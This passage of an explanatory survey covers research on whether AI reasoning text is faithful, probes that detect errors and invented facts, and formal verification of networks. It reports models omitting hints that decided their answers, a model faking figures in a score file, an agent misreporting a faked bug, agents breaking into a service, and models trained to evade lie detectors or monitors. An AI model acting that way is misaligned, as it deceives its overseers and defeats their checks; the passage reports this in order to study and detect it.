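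An explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong, because it can accurately describe bad reasoning. The shirt program was completely faithful, since Python got $48 by running exactly the lines a reader sees, and that made its mistake easy to find.

### Hints that models don't mention

Measuring faithfulness across thousands of answers would take too long with attribution graphs, so researchers more often use hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options. Suppose a model answers B, then switches to C when the prompt adds that a professor favours C. The hint almost certainly caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The team used six kinds of hint, including an answer hidden in the question's metadata and one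 that the prompt described as obtained through unauthorised access.

When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For hints that gave the model an unauthorised answer, those rates were 41% and 19% respectively. When the models didn't mention the hint, they usually wrote a plausible argument for the hinted option, as Haiku did with the cosine.

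*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an explanation can be faithful without mentioning the hint. No explanation can include everything that influenced a model, which is a good reason not to treat the 25% as the share of Claude's reasoning that is true. But these tests count only cases where the hint changed the answer, so a model that doesn't mention the hint leaves out the fact a user would most want to know. A model may also mention a hint that had no effect on it.

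Other tests alter the chain of thought itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the text short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after they delete half the reasoning, it probably didn't depend on that half. The results vary with the model and the task, so no single percentage describes how faithful a model is. The paper also cites evidence that models trained to reason at length are substantially more faithful than those that aren't.

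The newest figures suggest that whether a reader learns that a model used a hint depends heavily on which text they read. Reasoning models write a long "thinking" passage and then a separate answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword search of both texts from open-weight reasoning models, whose thinking text anyone can read. The thinking text acknowledged the hint in 87.5% of cases and the answer in only 28.6%, so a user who sees only the answer would miss most of the acknowledgments. A keyword search is crude, and these numbers aren't comparable with Chen's, but the gap is too wide for the crude method to explain.

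### Reasoning text that helps without being valid

Models often do better when they write out their reasoning, but this doesn't prove that the reasoning is sound. To test whether it is, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, each with a solution and a log of how a standard search algorithm had found it. The log lists every square that the algorithm considers and every square that it finishes with. Unlike with ordinary prose, a program can replay such a log and reject it if, for example, the search enters a wall.

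A model trained only on the solutions solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same type. A model also trained on the logs solved 79.9%, and nearly all of its correct solutions came with a valid log. The team then trained another model on shuffled logs, pairing each maze with a different maze's log. Every log this model wrote was invalid, yet it solved 83.3%. On a different type of maze, with loops and open spaces, the model trained on matching logs solved 56.2% and the one trained on shuffled logs solved 89.1%.

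Rewarding correct solutions didn't reliably make the logs better either. Reinforcement learning then raised the accuracy of the model trained on the right logs of the looping mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Developers commonly train large reasoning models in a similar way, by rewarding the final answer and ignoring the steps.

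*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) concludes that calling this text "thinking" is dangerous. The maze results show that text can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean, but not that this is common in large models, which learn from human writing where the reasons usually bear on the conclusions. Validity is also different from faithfulness. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends checking whether the steps are sound separately from how well they explain the model's answer. A model that reasons badly but reports its reasoning accurately would fail only the first check.

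### When a model can't do without the text

Defenders of reading the chain of thought reply that the hint experiments are too easy, because a model can follow a hint that the answer is C without writing anything down. If a task is too hard for the model to do internally, it has to use the text as working memory, where a reader can see what it is doing. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, repeated earlier experiments but made the undesirable behaviour harder, so that a model had to work something out before it could follow a hint. The working then appeared in the text. Models could learn to hide it, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

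Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned hints less often on the harder of their two sets of questions, which seems to contradict this. But a hint lets the model copy the answer instead of solving the problem, so it doesn't need written reasoning even when the question is hard.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) test more directly when the content of the text matters, though with very small models. They used artificial school maths problems whose steps a program can check, and trained each model on problems of up to 15 operations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

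| Reasoning text in training | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Correct, but with the opening scrambled | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| Copied from another problem | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

On problems of up to four operations, the models trained on text from other problems answered nearly every question correctly. By 15 operations they did little better than always answering zero, which would score about 15%. This supports the reply, because irrelevant text did no harm on problems the model could solve without it, but didn't help on harder ones. The mazes are still an exception, because irrelevant logs helped there even though the model did badly without any logs.

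The scrambled version makes the reply less reassuring, because it shows that a model can depend on text that a person can't follow. The models in that version learned to write a jumble of words and numbers before the readable steps, and they did as well as the models trained on clean text.

Clean training didn't guarantee valid reasoning either. The share of correct answers with an invalid step rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23, where the model needed the text most. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A model that counts a manatee's organs by adding the number of manatees instead of the number of glands gets the right total for the wrong reason. More than half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no error in format or arithmetic, so a reader could have found the mistake only by comparing each step with the problem.

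People already rely on this kind of text for serious purposes. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators from METR and Redwood Research read the agents' reasoning to work out what had happened. Puduppully and colleagues report that the investigators found agents recruiting one another into risky experiments, and one agent that considered sacrificing its own success for the group. These passages are probably good evidence, because the task was long and complicated and the plans match what the agents later did. A passage that looked innocent would be much weaker evidence, because models often don't mention a hint that decided their answer. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than before.

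## Detecting errors from a model's internal activity

Reading attribution graphs by hand is too slow for checking a chatbot's reasoning as it writes. A classifier might catch errors in time, if a model's internal activity looks different when it makes a mistake. The classifier learns from past mistakes and gives each new step a score. It doesn't test the step against the rules of arithmetic, as a calculator does, or against a source, as a search does, so it will raise some false alarms and miss some errors.

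### Classifying attribution graphs

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built a detector of this kind at Meta for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), judges a chain of thought one step at a time:

1. The researchers replace part of every layer with a trained substitute that does roughly the same computation using readable features. Each substitute has 131,072 features, and at most 128 can be active at once.
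2. When the model finishes a step, software draws an attribution graph for the last word or symbol and keeps only the parts with the most influence on the output.
3. The software reduces the graph to a fixed list of numbers. Some describe the whole graph, such as how many features are active and how sure the model is of its next word. Others describe how active the features are in each layer, or the graph's shape, such as how many arrows it has and how short a path leads from the prompt to the output.
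4. A classifier learns from the lists for steps already marked right or wrong, then scores new steps.

CRV needs the model's internal activity for each step, so the team couldn't use existing collections of labelled solutions. Instead, they had Llama evaluate logical expressions, such as "(True and False) or True", evaluate arithmetic expressions, and solve the GSM8K school maths problems. A larger Llama model labelled every step as correct or incorrect. For logic and arithmetic, the team also checked the steps with a program and kept only those where the two labels agreed.

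People who marked about 700 of the logic and arithmetic steps agreed with the larger model 84% of the time and with one another 87% of the time. Most disagreements were about steps after a first mistake, where a calculation can be correct but start from a wrong number. The team therefore discarded everything after the first wrong step in each solution, so their results cover only first errors.

The table shows, as a percentage, how often a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would give 50%.

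| Detector | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV trained on logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| CRV trained on arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| CRV trained on GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| CRV trained on all three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best of ten other methods | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

When trained and tested on the same kind of problem, CRV beat all ten alternatives, including simple probes and the model's confidence in its next word. But it transferred badly to other kinds of problem. The version trained on arithmetic did worse on GSM8K than a simple measure that needs no training, even though GSM8K problems are mostly arithmetic. Training on all three tasks recovered most of the loss.

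Zhao and colleagues attribute CRV's success to "structural fingerprints" that errors leave in the graph. In their tests, however, the graph's shape seemed to matter least. Removing the measurements of shape lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing those of individual features lowered it to 88.3.

### Correcting an error by changing a feature

In one of the arithmetic problems, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 before adding the other 7, which gave 98 and then a final answer of 105. The right answer is 7 × 21 = 147.

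CRV flagged the multiplication, and the team traced the flag to a very active last-layer feature that they associate with multiplying. They reran the model up to that point and switched the feature off. Llama then added 7 to 14, multiplied 21 by 7, and got 147. The team corrected another error by strengthening a feature that wasn't active enough.

The experiment is good evidence that the multiplication feature helped cause the mistake. It is weaker evidence that CRV detects mistakes, because switching off such a feature would presumably discourage multiplication even where multiplying is right. The team calls the result a proof of concept and says CRV takes too much computing to be a practical checker. A calculator would find the arithmetic errors with far less computing, so a method like this would be most valuable for reasoning that no program can check exactly.

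### Flagging invented names and dates

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, describe a much cheaper detector. It looks for invented names, dates, citations and similar details while the model is still writing. For each word or word fragment, a probe takes the list of numbers h from a layer near the end of the model and calculates

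p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A high p means the word probably belongs to an invented detail. The model has already computed h, so the probe adds almost no computation.

To get training labels, the team asked models for long, detailed answers about subjects such as medicine, famous people and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the names, dates and citations and searched the web for each one. The team counted a detail as invented if the search contradicted it or found too little evidence for it. A true but obscure detail could therefore get the wrong label, as it can with SAFE.

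An invented phrase may contain only one wrong word. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits may be wrong. The training therefore came to reward the probe for giving a high score to at least one word in an invented phrase, while every word in a genuine phrase had to score low.

The labels contain many errors. A person who repeated the search for 50 details agreed with Claude on 84%. When the team planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

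The next table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B on the same scale as before. The uncertainty measures include how much the model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. The stronger probe also uses small trained adjustments to the model's weights.

| Test | Best uncertainty measure | Simple probe | Stronger probe | Errors the stronger probe caught with 10% false alarms |
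|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 71.4 | 86.7 | 90.5 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 64.7 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 84.2 | 94.8 | 98.3 | 95% |
| Maths solutions | 79.3 | 86.4 | 87.5 | 65% |

The probes' training data contained no medical test questions or maths solutions. The maths result is more surprising because a wrong solution may contain no invented names or dates.

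Obeso's result also casts doubt on Zhao's comparison of probes with CRV. On Llama 3.1 8B, which Zhao also used, Obeso's simple probe scored 84.5 on maths solutions, while Zhao's probes scored only about 56 on GSM8K. The tests differ, since Obeso's probe judged whole solutions and Zhao's judged single steps. But Zhao's probes averaged the activity over each step, which could hide a signal that appears at only one word. A better probe might close much of the gap with CRV using a tiny fraction of the computation.

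Probes also worked well on text written by other models. Obeso and colleagues trained one probe on each of five models, then had each model read text that the others had written. The scores were usually within 2 to 4 points of those for a model reading its own text. The probes therefore probably detect whether the reading model recognises the facts. They can't depend mainly on how uncertain the writing model was, because the reading model has only the finished text.

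In a further experiment, Obeso and colleagues used a probe to stop Llama 3.3 70B and have it say "I don't know" when the probe's score got too high. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With the probe, a larger share of its answers were correct, but reducing false answers by a meaningful amount also removed about half of the correct ones. They conclude that the method isn't ready for real use.

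### How many alarms are right

The reliability of a detector's alarms depends on how common errors are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reasoning steps are wrong, and a detector catches 80% of the wrong steps but also flags 10% of the correct ones. It flags 40 wrong steps and 95 correct ones, so only 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30%, are right.

If b is the share of steps that are wrong, d is the share of wrong steps that the detector catches, and f is the share of correct steps that it flags, then

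share of alarms that are right = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The same detector gives very different results on models that make more or fewer mistakes:

| Wrong steps per 1,000 | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |

As models improve, alarms from an unchanged detector become less trustworthy. Longer solutions also give the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If false alarms occur independently, a correct ten-step solution has a 65% chance of triggering at least one.

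A detector like this can still save a reviewer a lot of work. If 50 of 1,000 steps contain errors, checking the 135 flagged steps would find 40 of the errors, while checking 135 steps at random would find about seven. Of the 865 unflagged steps, 10 would be wrong, an error rate of 1.2% compared with 5% across all steps.

CRV is much less useful when it has to catch nearly every error. About 6.6% of the GSM8K steps were wrong. At a setting that catches 95% of them, CRV also flags 80% of the correct steps, so only about 8% of the steps it flags are wrong, barely better than flagging steps at random. On arithmetic, where 1.2% of steps were wrong, about 3% of flagged steps would be wrong. At stricter settings, a larger share of the flagged steps are wrong, but CRV misses more errors.

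Obeso's stronger probe catches 72% of invented details in long answers and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine ones. About 27% of the details it flags would actually be invented if one detail in twenty were invented overall, and about 64% if one in five were. These estimates are rough because some of the apparent false alarms and misses must come from wrong labels.

### Reading concepts as words

An alarm from CRV or a probe doesn't explain what went wrong. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a way to read some of a model's internal activity as words without labelled examples.

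For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activity there would alter the activity in the final layer. They average this effect over 1,000 passages to get a table of numbers, J. If h is the activity in the layer and W is the table that the model uses to turn its final activity into a score for every word, then, leaving out some rescaling,

word scores = W × J × h

The highest-scoring words are those that the activity would tend to make the model say, immediately or later. They may not appear in its answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out the steps, 21 scored highest first, then 42, then the answer, 49.

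The lens can also reveal that a model has detected an error. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that "ERROR" appeared in the lens's output when Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out. In another case, a model that had to improve a system's performance score entered false figures in the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed them.

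To test whether the model uses these concepts, Gurnee and colleagues swapped them. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens before it answers. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Such swaps produced the expected new answer for 70% of 50 two-step questions on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes work by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

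The lens could show that a model had reached a wrong intermediate result even if the model didn't write out its steps. But it works only for concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and some of its readings make no sense to the researchers. It also doesn't show how concepts are connected. For example, a list containing "Forth", "Tay" and "replaced" wouldn't show whether the model had represented the Forth bridge as replacing the Tay bridge or the reverse.

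Some of the model's work doesn't pass through these concepts. When Claude breaks lines of text at a fixed width, it has to track their length, yet no numbers appear in the lens unless someone asks about the length. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that watching these concepts is enough to catch bad behaviour, because a well-practised habit might never appear in the lens.

### Correlation and cause

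A detector may respond to something that merely accompanies errors. Zhao and colleagues also tried building each graph just before the model wrote the step. On GSM8K, CRV scored 70.3 with these early graphs and 70.2 with graphs from the end of the step. The early graph can't contain the finished mistake, so CRV may partly be detecting problems that Llama tends to get wrong. On arithmetic, CRV scored 86.0 with the early graphs and 92.5 with the later ones, which suggests that the later graphs contain some evidence of the error itself.

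Gurnee and colleagues give more direct evidence that a probe can find information that the model isn't using for its answer. They showed Claude a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether they asked it to name the language or to continue the text. Replacing the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one made Claude name the wrong language, but it still continued the text in Spanish.

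They also built probes for unspoken intermediate concepts, such as the spider, and split each probe into two parts. The first part, which matched words in the lens, accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of trials. That fell to 6% when the researchers held the first part fixed, so most of what these probes measured had little effect of its own on the answer.

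An error detector doesn't need to identify the cause of an error if it only has to show someone where to look. But a developer who wants to repair the model, or a user who wants to know why an answer is wrong, needs the kind of causal evidence that comes from changing a feature inside the model and seeing how the output changes.

### New material

A detector can do worse than guessing on unfamiliar problems, as CRV did when it was trained on logic and tested on GSM8K. Probes have the same weakness to a lesser degree. When Obeso and colleagues trained probes only on short trivia answers, they scored about 10 points lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

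Varied training data seems to help a lot. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 5 points on short ones, and the medical and maths results show that some signals carry over to new subjects. But nobody can tell from these tests how well a probe will work on every new kind of text. For example, a company that wants to use a probe on tax advice should first test it on tax advice that an expert has checked.

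### Falsehoods that look like facts inside the model

If a model has learned a false claim from many sources, its internal activity may look the same as for a true one. The invented name "Brazilian aardvark" spread from Wikipedia into newspapers, and a model trained on those pages could write it with no sign of uncertainty. A probe trained on labels from search results might also miss the error, because the search could have returned the same pages and led to the name being labelled genuine.

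Obeso's transfer results are indirect evidence that a detector is limited by what its model has learned. Detectors based on larger models did better, and all detectors did worse on text from larger models. The team's explanation is that a large model may produce a true fact that a smaller one hasn't learned, so a detector based on the smaller model can't distinguish it from a fabrication. A detector should also miss a false claim that its model has learned as fact, although the experiments didn't test this directly.

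Outside labels can reduce the problem. For instance, if a model is often wrong about page numbers, a probe might learn to mark every page number as suspect, however familiar it seems. That would catch some confident errors but also flag correct page numbers.

Errors in how facts are connected are also hard to catch. In the false claim that the Forth Bridge replaced the Tay Bridge, both bridges are real, so there is no invented name to flag. Obeso and colleagues say that many factual errors are like this. Their labels sometimes cover a whole phrase instead of a name, so the probe can learn to detect some of these errors, but not reliably.

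### Training a model against its detector

Developers might want to use a detector in training by penalising the model whenever the score is high. The model can then lower the score by inventing fewer facts, or by still inventing them but changing its internal activity so that the probe no longer responds. If the probe calculates w · h, any change to h that reduces this sum lowers the score, and training rewards both solutions equally.

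In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave tested whether training against a lie detector teaches models to evade it. They used the detector to help decide which of a model's answers training should favour. With one common training method, some models learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough of the lies, or when training kept the model close enough to its original behaviour.

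A safer option is to use the detector only to examine the model after training. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write honest reflections on its work when someone interrupted it to ask. They then tested it without interruptions on cases where an agent had faked a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

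This training did not use the lens, so the lens's readings afterwards were independent evidence. Those readings included "ethical" and "honestly", and when the researchers suppressed these and related concepts, the dishonesty score rose back to 0.22. Developers who do train against a probe can look for evasion by checking a sample of the answers the probe passes against outside sources.

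## Extracting a program from a network and proving it correct

A detector that reads a network's internal activity will miss some errors, however well developers train it. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a more drastic remedy, which is to replace the network once it has learned its task. Developers would extract what the network learned as a readable program, prove that the program meets a specification, and run the program instead.

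Networks learn well because training can change millions of weights slightly and keep the changes that improve the answers. Nobody can adjust a Python program that way, since changing one character often breaks it. But Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this advantage matters only during training, so conventional software could run the finished algorithm just as well. That seems right for arithmetic, but nobody knows whether any program for recognising a face or judging the tone of an email is both as good as the network and simple enough to verify.

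Their argument about trust is much stronger. A very capable AI system might mislead the people who review its code, but it can't make a false theorem true. A small checker, like Lean's kernel, can verify a proof no matter what produced it, and Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof language Metamath written in 300 lines of Python. An AI system could therefore write both the program and the proof, and nobody would have to trust it, as long as people controlled the checker and the specification. The Riemann proof has since shown that this can work even for a proof too long to read, though the false Collatz disproof showed that a bug can make a checker accept a false proof.

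Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a system has no safety proof, there must be a way to make it unsafe. A computer has a finite number of states, so either it can reach an unsafe state, or checking every state proves that it can't. This is correct in principle, but checking every state could take longer than the age of the universe. In practice, the proof must be short enough to find and check.

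### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the extraction step for very small networks. Tegmark was part of the team. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers, called the hidden state, as a memory of what came before. If x is the next item, h the hidden state and y the output, then

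new h = f(old h, x)

y = g(new h)

Here f and g are small neural networks, and the goal is to replace both with exact formulas.

In one task, the network adds two 10-digit binary numbers, reading a pair of digits at a time from the right. The extraction works as follows:

1. Software searches for the smallest network that gets every test example right.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that gives the same answers, and rounds any weight that is very close to a whole number.
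3. It records the hidden states as the network works through many examples. For addition, 10,000 recorded states form four tight clusters, which can stand for the four values of two bits (00, 01, 10 and 11).
4. It tries all 24 ways of matching clusters to values, looks for formulas that reproduce the network's behaviour, and keeps the shortest program.

With its variables renamed and its layout tidied, the resulting program is:

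```
def add(s, t):
    carry = 0
    result = []
    for i in range(10):
        digit = carry ^ s[i] ^ t[i]
        carry = carry + s[i] + t[i] > 1
        result.append(digit)
    return result
```

The symbol ^ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the program starts with the right-hand digits, 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. The next column contains 1, 0 and the carried 1, so it also writes 0 and carries 1 there. It then writes the carried 1, which gives 100, or 4. The network does carry, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying a 1 although the model had used a different method.

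The method produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The team had kept only tasks that a network learned perfectly, so every failure was in extraction. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the tasks by writing programs from example inputs and outputs, but it missed 13 that extraction solved. Current language models would probably solve more of them than either method did.

Extraction worked for addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7. In some networks, noise put a few wrong entries in the table of behaviour, so no simple formula fitted it. Other networks stored a quantity on a continuous scale instead of in separate clusters. Large language models seem to do this too, since Haiku's rough estimate of a sum is continuous.

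Even a correct program can be strange to read. The program for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each number in the list, and outputs 884 minus the result.

Michaud and colleagues also proved the binary adder correct in Dafny, after translating it from Python and adding the annotations by hand. They write that the proof covers any binary numbers, but the Dafny code accepts only 10-digit ones. A computer could have tested all of the roughly one million pairs of such numbers. The specification also ignores a carry out of the last column, so 1023 + 1 = 0 counts as correct. A proof for numbers of any length would be more useful, because testing could not replace it.

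The extracted program doesn't have to work the same way as the network. Even if the program added by a completely different method, the proof would be just as useful, because people would run the program instead of the network. By contrast, the mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code mattered because mathematicians wanted to rely on the paper.

### Proving something about the network itself

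Nobody can yet extract a complete program from a large network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used their understanding of how a network works to prove a minimum accuracy for it. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

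The team found that all 151 networks use the same method, which is to give more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number that gets the most. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4. In the list 12, 5, 40, 37, the number 40 therefore gets about 41 times as much attention as 37 (the unrounded factor, cubed). The order of the numbers hardly matters.

The simplest proof of accuracy runs the network on all 16,777,216 possible lists and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the network works, but the amount of computation grows rapidly as the lists get longer. The team's other proofs use what they learned about the network to skip most of this computation.

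| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's structure to check only simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how attention works | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on the fact that if no single smaller number can outweigh the largest, no mixture of smaller numbers can either. To cover the list 12, 5, 40, 37, the proof only needs to check lists that contain 40, end in 37, and include at most one of 12 and 5. This takes about four million times less work than trying every list and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

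The third proof saves more work by grouping all the numbers well below the largest and assuming that the networks do as badly on every member of a group as on the worst one. Its guarantee falls to 70.2%, although the networks are as accurate as before. They get most of the remaining 30% of lists right, but the proof can't establish this.

### Why unexplained parts are costly

An explanation of a network always leaves something out. A researcher testing an explanation by experiment can remove the unexplained parts and see whether the answers change on typical inputs. In a proof, she has to assume that those parts cause as much error as they could.

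Suppose two parts of a network each add to the score for the correct answer. On some inputs the first part adds 10 and the second adds 0, and on the rest the first adds 0 and the second adds 10. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the lowest value of each part separately can guarantee only 0, because it combines two worst cases that never occur together. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping related parts of a calculation together. Without this step, the 70.2% guarantee would have been 34.9%.

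Small errors can also compound in a proof. The network's attention scores come from multiplying several tables of numbers, and replacing the final product with its single strongest pattern introduces only a small error. But if the proof simplifies each table separately to save work, the bound has to allow for the errors combining in the worst way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guaranteed accuracy is too low to be useful.

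The team could avoid this only by multiplying out the tables, which defeats the purpose of a short proof. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't build up across a network's layers. If they are right, the problem will be far worse in large models. If a proof can show only that each layer of a 30-layer model at most doubles an error, it has to allow for the error growing about a billion times larger by the end.

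One response is to give up worst-case proofs and estimate how the errors typically combine. These estimates would probably be much more realistic, but they would no longer be guaranteed to hold against an adversary who searches for the worst case.

Compact proofs are already useful for judging explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a way to test an explanation found by any other method. A good explanation should allow a short proof with a strong guarantee. Gross's results support this, since proofs that relied on the strongest attention pattern tended to give better guarantees for networks where that pattern was more dominant. A compact proof is a stricter test than the interventions on Haiku's addition features because it has to account for every input.

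### Extracting rules from image classifiers

Extraction can also cover only the last part of a network. NeSyFOLD, by Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, does this for convolutional networks, which recognise images with filters that respond to visual patterns. It treats each filter in the last convolutional layer as either on or off. A rule-learning program then finds rules that predict the image's label from these filters, and the rules replace the rest of the network. The researchers name each filter after the objects that activate it, so a rule might read "bathroom if there is a toilet and no bed".

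Anyone can check such a rule, and a solver could prove that the system never labels an image "bathroom" when the "bed" filter is on. But the filter is still part of a neural network. If it misses a bed under a pile of coats, the rule will give the wrong answer even though the proof still holds. The proof covers only how the system responds to the filter. Proving that the filter detects beds correctly would require a formal definition of what a bed looks like, which nobody has.

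Reducing each filter's response to on or off also discards information, which lowered accuracy in early versions. In 2025, Padalkar and colleagues trained the filters to behave more like switches from the start, bringing average accuracy to within 3% of the original networks. Their related system for vision transformers, NeSyViT, adds a layer trained to represent a few recognisable concepts at a time. They reported that it was 5% more accurate than a standard vision transformer, so readable rules don't always reduce accuracy.

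### Larger networks and readable designs

Later work on compact proofs has mostly moved to harder tasks rather than much larger networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation led to a proof about three times faster than trying every input, but the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for fewer than half of the networks. Yip and colleagues studied networks that add numbers the way hours add on a clock, and explained a type of layer that Gross's transformers lacked. Both are advances, but the networks are still tiny. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 100 fragments, and nobody can specify the right answer to each.

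The effort would be smaller if one explanation worked for many models. Sawant and Krejčí describe a common assumption that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If this is wrong, researchers will have to start again with every model. Gross's 151 networks support the assumption, and the weaker guarantees for Wu's networks make it less certain, but neither result is good evidence about language models.

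Developers could also train networks to be easier to read. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most weights were zero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. The circuits for simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string in Python code, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. But these models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and the team had difficulty making them much larger while keeping them readable.

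Yang proposes making only a model's checkpoints readable, because a network that gave each dimension a single meaning could represent far fewer concepts. This approach suits formal proof because a developer could prove that the amount refunded never exceeds the purchase price without explaining the network that estimates the refund.

For a general-purpose model, someone would have to decide which concepts the checkpoints use. Yang cites Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down general knowledge as rules, as evidence that people can't do this by hand. He suggests merging existing collections of symbols from many fields, which would require someone to resolve the contradictions between them.

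### Guarantees about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to guarantee how an AI system affects the world. Unlike a proof that a program adds correctly, such a guarantee requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves either that the system meets the specification or that the probability of violating it is below some bound. The system can remain an unreadable network, because the verifier can check its outputs.

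The case for this approach starts with the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. A developer could also hide a trigger for bad behaviour that no practical test would find. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for mathematical models, but engineers still add large safety margins because their models are approximate. Their calculations give a well-founded estimate of the risk, which is less than the proposal promises.

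Critics object that a proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world itself. NASA's engineers used formal tools to check part of the electronics that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. These checks could rule out certain design errors but couldn't guarantee that the parachute would open or that no transistor would fail.

The objection is strongest in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that machines for making DNA should not run without a proof of safety. To prove that a new sequence is harmless, someone would have to predict what it could do inside a human body. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says this is like asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what much of our genetic material does. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very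 simple bacterial cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them far more complicated.

Even a perfect theory of biology would need accurate data about the body in question. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

They have three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a proof covers n steps and the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The system then stays safe with a probability of at least

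(1 − ε)ⁿ

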